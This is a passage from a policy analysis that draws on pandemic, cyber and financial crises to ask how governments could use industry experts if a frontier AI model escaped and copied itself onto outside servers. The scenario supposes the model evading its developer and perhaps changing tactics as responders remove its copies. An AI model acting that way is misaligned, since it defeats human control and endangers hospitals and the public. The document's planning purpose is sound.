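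Consensus was one of the more contentious parts of the system. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching it delayed advice by two days at most. Hallett thought it was worth the delay, partly because, as Van-Tam argued, a prime minister who hears several conflicting opinions will ask which scientist to listen to, and the country will end up relying on one person's view. But the minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who disagreed with some of the advice, thought this steered ministers towards too few options. Hallett recommends that future minutes state how confident the group is and explain the reasons for any uncertainty. She would also like advisers to offer ministers a range of options.

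The advice was also narrow. SAGE's job did not include economics, and the government had no equivalent body for it. The Treasury was supposed to fill the gap but never modelled the overall cost of a lockdown. Its chief economist told the inquiry that there were too many unknowns. As late as October 2020, Johnson was asking in a note for "some SERIOUS economic analysis". In Friday's incident, officials could make the same mistake if they brought in people who understand the model but nobody who can estimate how a shutdown would affect hospitals.

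Hallett agreed with the many witnesses who said that "following the science" blurred the line between advising and deciding. The phrase suggested that scientists had chosen the policy, which made it harder to hold ministers responsible, and she thinks it may have contributed to the abuse. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, said ministers had used it as a "shield".

That line is also hard to maintain when ministers can't follow the reasoning behind the advice, because they can accept or reject it but can't really weigh it against anything else. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Ministers repeatedly mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. The confusion went both ways, because officials sent SAGE's sub-groups questions that were too vague, or too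 detailed for the evidence to answer, often with very short deadlines.

### Northern Ireland's smaller system

Northern Ireland shows what can happen when a government has very few experts. It had no government-wide scientific adviser, and ministers relied on two people in the health department: Michael McBride, the chief medical officer, and Ian Young, a part-time scientific adviser with no deputy. Young was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020. He did not set up a group to interpret SAGE's papers for local ministers until 27 April, and Hallett linked the delay to his absence. McBride warned of "single critical points of failure" in small jurisdictions. CAISI has a small staff and probably has the same weakness.

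McBride also had a non-financial conflict of interest. He was responsible for much of his department's policy and part of its operational response, as well as for advising the rest of the government. He told the inquiry that it almost seemed as if he was trying to wear two hats. Hallett found it difficult to see how his advice could be free of his department's interests, and recommended making the post independent. A government AI institute that had tested a model and judged it safe might have a similar conflict if the model later escaped, since its reputation would be at stake.

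### Paying and registering experts

Most of SAGE's outside scientists received no pay for the work, so the government relied on their goodwill and that of their employers. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the sub-group on the environment, said some officials seemed to forget the scientists had other jobs. Hallett called this way of getting critical advice neither sustainable nor fair, and recommended paying advisers and using a public process to build a register of experts.

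In its reply, the UK Government (2026) said that SAGE already had a register, which it would refresh during 2026. By 2027 it plans to review participants' terms and write guidance on compensating universities and private companies whose staff do a lot of work for SAGE. This could matter for AI because SAGE already draws on experts from industry, so a frontier developer could lend Britain a researcher for a long emergency and receive public money for her time. The government says any payments must be transparent and protect SAGE's independence. Independence would be easier to protect if the researcher worked for a rival developer rather than the company whose model had escaped.

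### Kate Bingham and the Vaccine Taskforce

Bingham has a degree in biochemistry and was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm that builds and invests in biotech companies. In May 2020 Johnson made her the unpaid chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, which chose the vaccines Britain would back and negotiated with their makers.

Bingham had less formal power than her public profile suggested. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she said that she set the strategy and built the team, while the taskforce made its deals through the civil service. A committee of ministers took the large spending decisions, officials took the smaller ones, and the business secretary answered to Parliament for the money. Bingham had a great deal of influence as an adviser and operator, but elected politicians were still the decision-makers.

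A health department official examined Bingham's business activities before the appointment, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She resigned from Alchemab, a biotech company in which SV had invested, and the government said she had "stepped away" from SV itself. She had said that SV did not invest in companies working on COVID vaccines. But Pharmafile's *Head of UK's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce faces questions over biotech fund* (2020) reported that SV owned shares in Alchemab and another company, Adimab, that had worked on antibody treatments for the disease. According to Goodwin in The London Economic, the government replied that she no longer had any knowledge of, or influence over, either company's operations.

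Two months after her appointment, SV announced a $65 million (£49 million) investment in one of its funds from British Patient Capital, a state-owned investor. The press release mentioned her taskforce job, according to East Devon Watch's *Vaccine taskforce chief may benefit from £49m UK investment* (2020). Rachel Reeves, then an opposition politician, demanded to know how the government had managed any "real or perceived conflict of interest".

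Someone who steps away from a firm stops running it but may still profit if it does well. Bingham confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she had been a managing partner at SV during the pandemic and still was. None of this shows that she favoured a company in which she had an interest, but the government could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing exactly what she had given up.

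Bingham also drew criticism after newspapers reported that she had shown government documents to American investors at an online conference that cost $200 to attend. According to NHS For Sale, a campaign website that summarised the reports, ministers had not approved her appearance, although Bingham said officials had. An executive who comes in from industry for a few months will keep her professional contacts, and in an AI incident a careless remark to one of them could move share prices or help an attacker.

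The vaccination programme was a clear success. The public began receiving an effective vaccine within a year of the first COVID case, and by one study's estimate it saved nearly half a million lives in England and Scotland, according to Hello Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"*. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reported that by June 2022 about 87% of people over 12 had received two doses.

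It is harder to say how much of this was due to Bingham. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praised the taskforce, but also credited Britain's research base, its medicines regulator and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) compared the vaccine programme with the government's search for treatments, which was slower and more bureaucratic. The comparison suggests that the taskforce's independence, priority and funding helped. But the taskforce had all three at once, and finding a treatment is a different scientific problem from developing a vaccine, so the comparison can't show how much difference an outside leader made.

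### Moncef Slaoui and Operation Warp Speed

Slaoui had run the vaccine business at GlaxoSmithKline and sat on the board of Moderna, a biotech company developing a COVID vaccine. On 15 May 2020, President Trump named him the top scientific adviser to Operation Warp Speed, a $12 billion programme to develop and distribute vaccines. He led it with an army general, Gustave Perna.

In April the government had agreed to give Moderna up to $483 million. Thirteen days after receiving the award, Moderna granted Slaoui options to buy 18,270 shares, on top of the 137,168 options he already had, according to KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID*. The Los Angeles Times (2020) valued all his options at about $10 million when he was appointed. The following Monday, Moderna published promising early test results and its share price rose sharply.

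Slaoui left Moderna's board and sold his stake. He promised to donate to cancer research whatever the shares had gained between the evening before the announcement and the sale. But he insisted on keeping about $10 million of stock in GSK, which was developing a rival vaccine with the French company Sanofi. "I won't leave those shares because that's my retirement," he said, according to ProPublica's *Trump's Vaccine Czar Refuses to Give Up Stock in Drug Company*.

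As a federal employee, Slaoui would have had to sell his GSK shares or stay out of decisions that affected them, and he said he wouldn't take the job on those terms. The health department instead hired him as a consultant under a contract effective 18 May, according to the public radio station WSHU (2020). The ethics rules mostly don't cover contractors, and the administration used this gap to hire the programme's joint leader.

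Walter Shaub, a former head of the Office of Government Ethics, called the arrangement a "sham" (Common Dreams, 2020). He argued that the job made Slaoui a special government employee, subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. The consumer group Public Citizen asked the government to rule on his status. Its *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui* pointed out that he answered to the president and would probably direct other people on the project and make official decisions. The argument seems strong, because a contractor isn't supposed to have that kind of authority.

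The White House replied that it had reviewed Slaoui's links with several companies and found no conflict in several cases, because his advisory roles had nothing to do with the coronavirus. That doesn't answer the objection about GSK, since the US government agreed to buy an initial 100 million doses of GSK and Sanofi's vaccine.

The scientific results were mostly excellent. US regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine in December 2020, seven months after Slaoui's appointment. A week earlier, they had authorised the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, which Warp Speed had ordered in advance. The GSK and Sanofi vaccine, however, gave weak results in older people and missed the first wave of vaccinations. Distribution also went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year but reached about 3 million.

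We can't tell from that outcome whether Slaoui's shares influenced his advice. But Warp Speed backed several vaccines at once, so a bias towards one company could waste money without making the programme fail. Officials deciding whether to shut down a single AI model would not have that protection against biased advice.

### Patrick Vallance's GSK shares

Vallance was a senior executive at GSK before he joined the government in 2018. In September 2020 the Telegraph revealed that he still had a deferred bonus of 43,111 GSK shares, worth about £600,000. He had already sold more than £5 million of shares from his time there. He chaired the government's expert panel on vaccines, and in July GSK and Sanofi had agreed to supply Britain with up to 60 million doses, according to Peat (2020) in The London Economic.

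The health secretary, Matt Hancock, denied that there was a conflict of interest and defended Vallance's motives. But he said he had learned about the shares from a newspaper, according to Jersey Evening Post's *No conflict of interest in Vallance holding vaccine company shares* (2020). Hancock had therefore relied on Vallance's advice without knowing about an interest that might have changed how he interpreted it. The government later published a register of SAGE members' interests, according to Research Professional News' *Move follows calls for transparency on potential conflicts of interest*.

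Vallance kept an interest in his former company after he left, through a deferred bonus that resembles the unvested stock of a frontier developer's employee. A researcher who moves from a frontier developer to CAISI or AISI could easily be in the same position. An agency that recruits from industry needs to find out about such interests when it hires someone and tell the officials who will use that person's advice.

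### How far the comparison holds for AI

*Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI planners can learn from pandemic preparedness, including the value of drills, clear roles and a direct line to the president. But it points out that scientists understand biological threats much better than they understand frontier AI systems, and that AI emergencies could take more varied forms.

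Most of SAGE's outside scientists came from universities, where several teams could model the same epidemic and challenge one another's results. Independent SAGE could challenge the official advice because it could work from many of the same data. If an AI model escaped, outside experts would need the developer's logs before they could do the same.

The executives also had different incentives from the managers of an AI developer whose model has escaped. Drug companies hadn't caused the pandemic, and they stood to make money by helping to end it. Slaoui's shares gave him a reason to prefer one vaccine over another, but not to want the programme to fail. An AI developer may lose money from the measures that would protect the public. The vaccine programmes are therefore better evidence for bringing in an executive from a cloud or security company than for putting the developer's own managers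 in charge.

A two-day delay to reach consensus is small in a pandemic, but in an AI incident that starts on a Friday night it would take up most of the weekend. A group like SAGE would probably be more useful for deciding when a model could run again than for deciding whether to cut off servers that night. Hiring one person can be faster. Slaoui's contract took effect three days after Trump announced his appointment, although the two sides must have been talking before then. The speed also came partly from avoiding the ethics rules for government employees.

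On the first night of an AI incident, a government would depend mostly on experts it already employed. Vallance and Whitty could question outside scientists as equals and explain the answers to a prime minister who struggled with graphs. Britain had taken less care to maintain the rest of its in-house science. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in the year before the pandemic, and the government then allocated £37 billion to a new test and trace service. Vallance told the inquiry that years of cuts to the agency's science budget must have limited what it could do. He compared public health science to an army, which has to be ready even when there is no war.

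## Companies and agencies in major cyber incidents

Governments probably have more practice working with private companies in cyber emergencies than in any other kind of emergency. The US government has paid for a standing team of outside experts since 1988, and since 2016 it has had written rules about which agency leads the response. Companies still do much of the work, because they own the networks, write the software and employ most of the people who can investigate a break-in.

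### The Morris worm and CERT

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine began to spread from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written it. Within 24 hours it had hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*, a 30th-anniversary history.

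Nobody was in charge of the response to the Morris worm. Two people at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the researchers at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop it, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Morris tried to help through a friend, who posted an anonymous message explaining how to block the worm, but the network was so congested that few people saw it in time. The researchers managed without him because they had copies of the program and could take it apart. Some also worked with the people who maintained the Berkeley software the worm exploited and could write the fixes.

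One of the DARPA pair, William Scherlis, then recommended a permanent team. Twelve days after the worm appeared, DARPA's deputy director for research happened to meet the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to set up such a team. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 13 December, less than six weeks after the worm appeared.

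DARPA (1988) explained that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house, because there were too many kinds of computer and network. The experts would therefore stay in their laboratories and companies, and the CERT Coordination Center would keep a network of contacts, including engineers, site managers, officials and investigators, and connect them in an emergency. The centre's staff are neither civil servants nor employees of the companies whose software they examine, which gives them some independence from both government and those companies. For example, the centre normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after telling the vendor, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it, although it has no power to order anyone to act.

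In October 2023, a federal advisory committee, NAIAC, proposed copying this model for AI. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) recommended a rapid response team that would catalogue incidents, test models and coordinate responses to AI threats in commercial, civilian government and military systems. The Commerce Department would be its lead sponsor, and a federally funded research centre would run it. The committee, some of whose members came from industry, thought companies might have to share proprietary information and would need a trusted place to do so. Carnegie Mellon's institute set up its own AI security incident response team that autumn.

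A contact network works well when many organisations each know part of the answer. In Friday's incident, the centre could quickly find people who understood the hospitals' software and the cloud providers' networks. But nearly all of the contacts who could answer questions about the model itself would probably work for the developer.

### Who leads under Directive 41

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called Presidential Policy Directive 41, divides the federal response into three jobs that run at the same time:

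- The FBI leads the threat response. It collects evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to disrupt them.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads the asset response. It helps victims protect their systems and looks for others at risk.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

If the victim is a private company, it deals with its own customers, lawyers and publicity, and the government usually stays out of that.

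When an incident is likely to do demonstrable harm to the country's security, economy or public health, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. White House security committees can call for one, as can any two agencies that regularly take part in cyber planning. The agencies must form one if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could have catastrophic effects. The group brings in the department responsible for each affected sector, such as the health department for hospitals, and can include companies and non-profits. Each agency keeps its powers and command of its staff. A company that joins can therefore advise officials and carry out technical work, but joining gives neither side new power over the other.

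The Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) also has useful rules for recovery. The federal agency that owns a system decides when to restart it, but if the outage affects other agencies or services to the public, the lead agencies must first give the owner a written recommendation, with any caveats. Nothing similar applies to a private company's system. A developer could voluntarily follow such a procedure before restarting an AI model, and a written warning would make it much harder for its executives to claim later that nobody had told them about the risk.

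Directive 41 would probably apply to Friday's incident even before the copies did any damage, because its definition of a cyber incident covers imminent danger to computer systems and doesn't require an attacker. The FBI would investigate how the copies got out, and CISA would help the three companies. No agency has the job of explaining what the model might do next. CAISI could join the group through the Commerce Department, but only if someone thought to invite it.

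The directive appears to be still in force, although the plan based on it dates from 2016. CISA published a draft update in December 2024, and the consultation closed in February 2025. Matthews's late-2026 Newsweek article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still describes the update as a draft and the 2016 plan as the existing framework. The draft includes a six-level severity scale, from white for an unconfirmed or trivial event to black for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. The scale gives officials and companies common terms for describing cyberattacks, but they still lack such terms for AI incidents.

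The agencies have changed more than the plan has. About 1,000 people have left CISA (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*), so it has fewer people to send to help victims. In November 2026, CISA gave its staff new guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Industry wants a larger role, and the biggest goal of the new Alliance for Critical Infrastructure is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

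### SolarWinds

The best-known test of this structure began in late 2020, when staff at the security company FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone to a colleague's account. They traced the breach to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Hackers had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build its software and hidden a back door in updates that up to 18,000 customers installed, including several US federal agencies.

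FireEye reported its findings to SolarWinds on 12 December and published them the next day. It had no general legal duty to tell the government. By then, the hackers had been inside some networks for about nine months. The Justice Department had already noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in the spring and asked outside firms and SolarWinds for help, but none of them recognised how serious it was.

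CISA used FireEye's analysis to make a fast decision. On the night FireEye published it, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion systems by noon the next day. It could only advise private customers.

Companies also disabled part of the hackers' infrastructure. The back door contacted an internet domain for instructions, and FireEye found that certain replies from that domain would make the back door shut down. Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy helped FireEye turn this into a kill switch within days. But the kill switch didn't remove other ways in that the hackers had already created, so each victim still had to search its own network.

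The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA. The government was better placed than the companies to establish who was responsible, and in April 2021 it formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. But agencies couldn't see much of the intrusion by themselves. The government's network sensors mostly looked for known threats. The hackers used servers inside the United States, where the NSA has little authority to watch private networks, and Microsoft held many of the records of activity in agencies' cloud accounts. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company's contracts prevented it from telling one part of the government that another had been hacked. It had to ask each affected agency to pass on the news.

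Microsoft's position was also awkward because it was helping to analyse an attack in which the hackers had got into its own network, viewed some of its source code and exploited weaknesses in how organisations used its identity software. Its advice was still valuable because no one else could see across so many customers. Officials could check parts of it against the work of FireEye and other security firms, which competed with Microsoft and had their own evidence.

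In March 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, the White House for the first time invited private firms to join the next coordination group early on. It later credited them with speeding up work on a Microsoft tool that let small organisations protect their servers in one click. The FBI also got a court's permission to delete the hackers' access tools from hundreds of private computers without asking the owners first. Government staff can therefore work directly on other people's machines, at least when they know exactly which file to delete. Officials would find this harder to justify against an AI agent if they weren't sure what it had changed.

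### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed couldn't download the fix.

Only CrowdStrike could stop sending the faulty file and issue a corrected one. Microsoft, which made the operating system but not the update, sent engineers to help and released a recovery tool. The customers' own technicians did most of the work, and they often had to restart each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. It took about ten days to get nearly all the computers working again.

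A government would have gained very little by keeping CrowdStrike out of the response because of its conflict of interest. The company was at fault and faced lawsuits, but it wanted the computers working again as much as its customers did. In the model of biased advice, its bias about the repair was close to zero, so it made sense to let it choose the fix. It had a stronger reason to slant its account of why the update had gone wrong. Outsiders could partly check that account because the faulty file was on millions of customers' machines and CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code.

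An AI model that simply stopped working would be a similar case, but in Friday's incident the developer's interests would differ much more from the public's.

Quick fixes can also be dangerous. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that companies that release updates quickly sometimes test them less well, and that this caused many of the outages in late 2026. Officials who press a developer for a quick patch should therefore ask who has tested it and on what.

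### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work the following year. It was loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its members came from agencies such as the FBI, NSA and CISA and from private organisations, including Google, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. They served part-time alongside their ordinary jobs. The board could not compel a company to cooperate.

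The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, and the second covered Lapsus$, a group of mostly young hackers. Biden had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, but ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board never reviewed it.

The board's third and most important review was about Microsoft. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department detected them first, partly because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than many customers had. The board's 2024 report found that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft still couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key. It had also left an inaccurate explanation on its website for months after realising the error, and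 corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly.

This is probably the closest cyber parallel to a developer explaining its own model's escape. Microsoft knew far more about its systems than anyone else, yet it couldn't answer a central question and was slow to say so publicly. A customer with good logs and a board with time to ask follow-up questions both learned things that Microsoft's own account would have left out.

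In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Jeff Greene (2025) credits the report with pushing Microsoft's chief executive to tell staff to put security first, and calls this "no small feat". Greene helped design the board when he led the drafting of Biden's order, and he later sat on it, so he has a reason to think well of it. Microsoft had also announced a security programme some months before the report. But the chief executive gave the instruction within weeks of the report, and it seems likely that the criticism had some effect.

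#### Industry members and recusals

Critics objected that serving executives on the board could end up judging their own competitors, customers or suppliers. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, some outside experts argued for full-time members, who would have fewer such ties. The board relied on recusal. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, so she stayed out of the Microsoft review. That was a sensible precaution, since Google later cited the report when promoting its own office software as a safer alternative.

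Greene defends the board's mixed membership because expertise is spread across government, companies and universities. But he admits that members often recused themselves, and that the board could hire specialists for a particular review but couldn't easily replace recused members with new voting members. He suggests letting it appoint temporary voting members.

The problem would be worse for AI. Cloud security has enough experts that a board can recuse one company's executive and still understand the subject, but an AI board with strict recusals would have the same shortage of experts as the EU's scientific panel.

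#### Dismissal and attempts to replace it

The Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, along with those of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The department's memo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, said the reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never finished. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) warned that fewer experts would be left to help officials respond to major incidents. In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board, according to MeriTalk. When Greene wrote in September 2025, the order that created the board was still in force, but the administration had appointed no new members.

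The AI incidents of 2026 revived the idea. In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a board of five people, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would have to approve. Each would serve for five years, and no party could hold more than three of the seats. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses. It would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses.

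Markey argues that the public can't depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their own failures. Developers control the scope, terms and timing of the access they give outside evaluators, as Johnson points out, but a subpoena would change that. In November, members of both parties proposed their own cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

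#### Why a review board shouldn't run the response

Even a well-staffed board would be little help during an acute incident. Greene thinks a board should not open a review until responders have contained the incident, because its questions would distract them. Responders also need immediate best guesses from a company's engineers, including embarrassing details, whereas investigators need a complete and accurate record that may later show who made a mistake.

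In the Salt Typhoon case, CISA managed the review board while also helping the telephone companies remove the hackers. Some companies worried that whatever they told CISA's responders would reach the board. Greene spent his last months at the agency assuring them that it wouldn't. He was astonished that they were more comfortable sharing sensitive information with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA.

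Greene suggests moving the board's staff to the Office of the National Cyber Director. That made sense in 2025, but Clayton now runs both that office and the AI task force, so one person might oversee both the response and the review. Markey's board would coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. The board would not assign legal fault, which should make engineers more willing to talk to it. But a developer's lawyers would probably want clear limits on what CAISI's staff could pass on before they let anyone speak freely during an incident.

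### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union has tried to arrange outside help before an emergency starts. Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, private security companies agree to join a reserve that helps governments with serious cyber incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve. In August 2025 the European Commission agreed to provide €36 million for the reserve over three years. That is about €12 million a year for the whole EU, roughly what the US government spent on CAISI in 2025.

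The companies must meet standards of competence, integrity and independence before ENISA will contract them, and their staff need security clearances where a country requires them. A national cyber authority that needs help sends ENISA a request describing the incident, what the authority has already done and what help it wants. The incident must be significant or large-scale, and the country must also use its own resources. ENISA is supposed to answer within 48 hours. EU institutions and some neighbouring countries, including Moldova, can also ask for help.

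Governments can use any responder time they have paid for but don't need on preparation, such as testing networks for weaknesses. This keeps a skilled team busy between emergencies, which Greene noticed was a problem for the American board. The reserve has little public record so far of handling real emergencies, so it is better evidence of how to write such contracts than of how well they work.

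For an AI incident, the contracts could remove most of the delays that American officials would face in hiring an expert over a weekend, because the vetting, price and legal terms would already be settled. But a 48-hour wait for an answer would take up the whole weekend, so any AI version would need a faster way to approve requests. The independence rule would also be harder to apply, because an AI evaluator may depend on the developer for access to models and for future work, whereas a security company usually has no stake in the software it is cleaning up.

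### What cyber responders could do about an AI model

Many parts of Friday's incident would be familiar to a cyber responder. The copies are files running on servers, with network connections and stolen or borrowed credentials. A team from Mandiant (the response firm that was part of FireEye in 2020) or one of its many rivals could find them, preserve the evidence and remove them without knowing how the model was trained. Governments could hire several such firms, and few would have ties to the developer beyond selling it security services.

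Responders to an AI incident would have much more trouble predicting what the model would do next. FireEye could find the conditions under which the Orion back door would shut down because its behaviour was written in code that a person can read. Even a model's developers can't read its intentions from its weights, so the best available evidence would be their records of how it had behaved in training and tests. An agent may also change tactics when responders start removing copies, whereas the Orion back door relied on its human operators to do that.

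Governments would also have fewer competing firms to rely on in an AI incident. During SolarWinds, several firms examined the same malicious code and could correct one another within days. Only a handful of organisations could do that for a frontier model, even if the developer shared everything. The number of people able to do this work could grow, for instance through the reserve corps LawAI proposes, and CISA has already rehearsed AI incidents with companies. For now, a government could expect cyber responders to do most of the tracing and removal, but it would still get most of its information about the model from the developer.

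## Bankers, officials and contractors in financial crises

When a large financial firm is about to fail, the people who best understand its position usually work for the firm, its lenders or its rivals, and nearly all of them stand to gain or lose from what the government does. American officials have called bankers together to arrange a rescue, put former bankers in charge of the response, and paid companies to do the technical work. Officials need the industry much less when an ordinary bank fails, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has its own staff and the legal power to take the bank over.

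### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet on small differences between prices. After Russia stopped paying some of its debts in August 1998, the fund told its investors it had lost 52% since the start of the year. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had no authority over hedge funds. McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that his staff saw the details because the fund's partners offered to present them.

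On Sunday 20 September, Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, took a team to the fund's offices with a Treasury official. They found that its positions were much larger than other traders had imagined. McDonough thought that if the fund's more than 75 trading partners had all tried to sell at once, some credit markets might have stopped working for a day or more.

Early on Tuesday, Fisher met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms he thought knew most about the fund and had strong reasons to want a solution. The Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. Two working groups concluded that the banks couldn't take over the fund's positions, while a third designed a plan for many firms to put in new money together. By Wednesday evening, 14 firms had agreed and two had declined. The 14 firms contributed about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund (Congressional Research Service,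 *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, 1999), and the government spent nothing.

The New York Fed hosted the talks and conveyed a sense of urgency, but its officials stayed out of the working groups and did not negotiate the terms. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, defended the Fed's role to Congress as an attempt to make an orderly outcome more likely. Officials could leave the details to the banks because the banks would have lost money in a disorderly collapse, so their interests on the main question were close to the public's.

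Their interests differed on smaller questions. Goldman was helping to design the joint rescue, but it also belonged to a group led by the investor Warren Buffett that offered on Wednesday morning to buy the fund's portfolio. McDonough suspended the joint talks until that offer lapsed at lunchtime. Some people at the fund also suspected Goldman of copying the fund's positions while examining its books, which Goldman denied. A rival developer that sent engineers to study an escaped model could face the same suspicion, because those engineers would see a competitor's most valuable secrets.

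### The Lehman weekend

Ten years later, officials tried to do the same for Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, the heads of the big Wall Street firms came to the New York Fed, where Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told them there would be no public money. Bankers from these firms spent the weekend valuing Lehman's worst assets. By Sunday the firms had provisionally agreed to finance tens of billions of dollars of those assets so that Barclays, a British bank, could buy the rest of Lehman. The sale fell through, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

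The immediate obstacle to selling Lehman to Barclays was that Barclays needed a shareholder vote to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Bank of America, the other likely buyer, had decided to buy Merrill Lynch.

But a bankers' rescue was also much less likely to work in 2008. In 1998 most of the firms paid $300 million each, which they could easily afford, and could then hold the fund's positions until prices recovered. Lehman had to borrow huge sums every night to stay open, so it needed a buyer that lenders trusted. Several of the firms in the talks were also in danger themselves. The firms had seen the Fed lend about $29 billion in March to help JPMorgan Chase buy another investment bank, Bear Stearns, so they had some reason to doubt that the government would refuse to pay.

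In Friday's AI incident, an official could probably get the large cloud companies on a call within an hour. They would probably agree to block the escaped copies if this cost them little, but would be harder to persuade if it meant cutting off paying customers. A rival developer that suspected its own models had escaped would be in Merrill Lynch's position, with good reason to keep its engineers working on its own problem.

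An essay on the website Federal Reserve History concludes from the events of 1998 that the country needs an established way to deal with failing firms, so that the Fed doesn't have to coordinate private deals at the last minute. There was still none for AIG, a giant insurer, when the Fed lent it $85 billion the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, later testified that the government had no power to seize AIG and wind it down, as the FDIC can with a bank. He called the Fed "the only fire station operating", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Federal Bailout of AIG* (2011).

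In November 2008 the New York Fed asked eight of the banks that AIG owed money to accept less than they were due. Seven refused, and UBS offered to give up perhaps 2% if all the others did the same. The banks were paid in full, about $62 billion. Neil Barofsky, the inspector general for the bailout programme, told Congress that officials should have tried harder. They had mostly telephoned mid-level executives about AIG, whereas a few weeks before those calls they had summoned the heads of nine big banks to Washington, told them the country needed them to accept government capital, and got all nine to agree.

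The comparison makes Barofsky's case look stronger than it is, because the nine banks were receiving $125 billion on fairly generous terms, while AIG's creditors were being asked to give up money. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, also pointed out that AIG faced a credit downgrade if there was no deal by 10 November, and thought it would be wrong to use regulatory powers to extract a discount. Still, Barofsky had learned that the French regulator, which had backed two of the refusals, would have considered a negotiation at a high enough level, so a call from a senior enough official might have saved a few billion dollars.

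### Henry Paulson and Goldman Sachs

Paulson was Goldman's chief executive until he became Treasury secretary in 2006. He sold all his Goldman shares and promised to have no substantive contact with the firm's executives without an ethics waiver, according to the New York Times' *Paulson's Calls to Goldman Tested Ethics* (2009). These terms were stricter than those his predecessors had accepted, and the share sale removed his most obvious financial interest in the firm.

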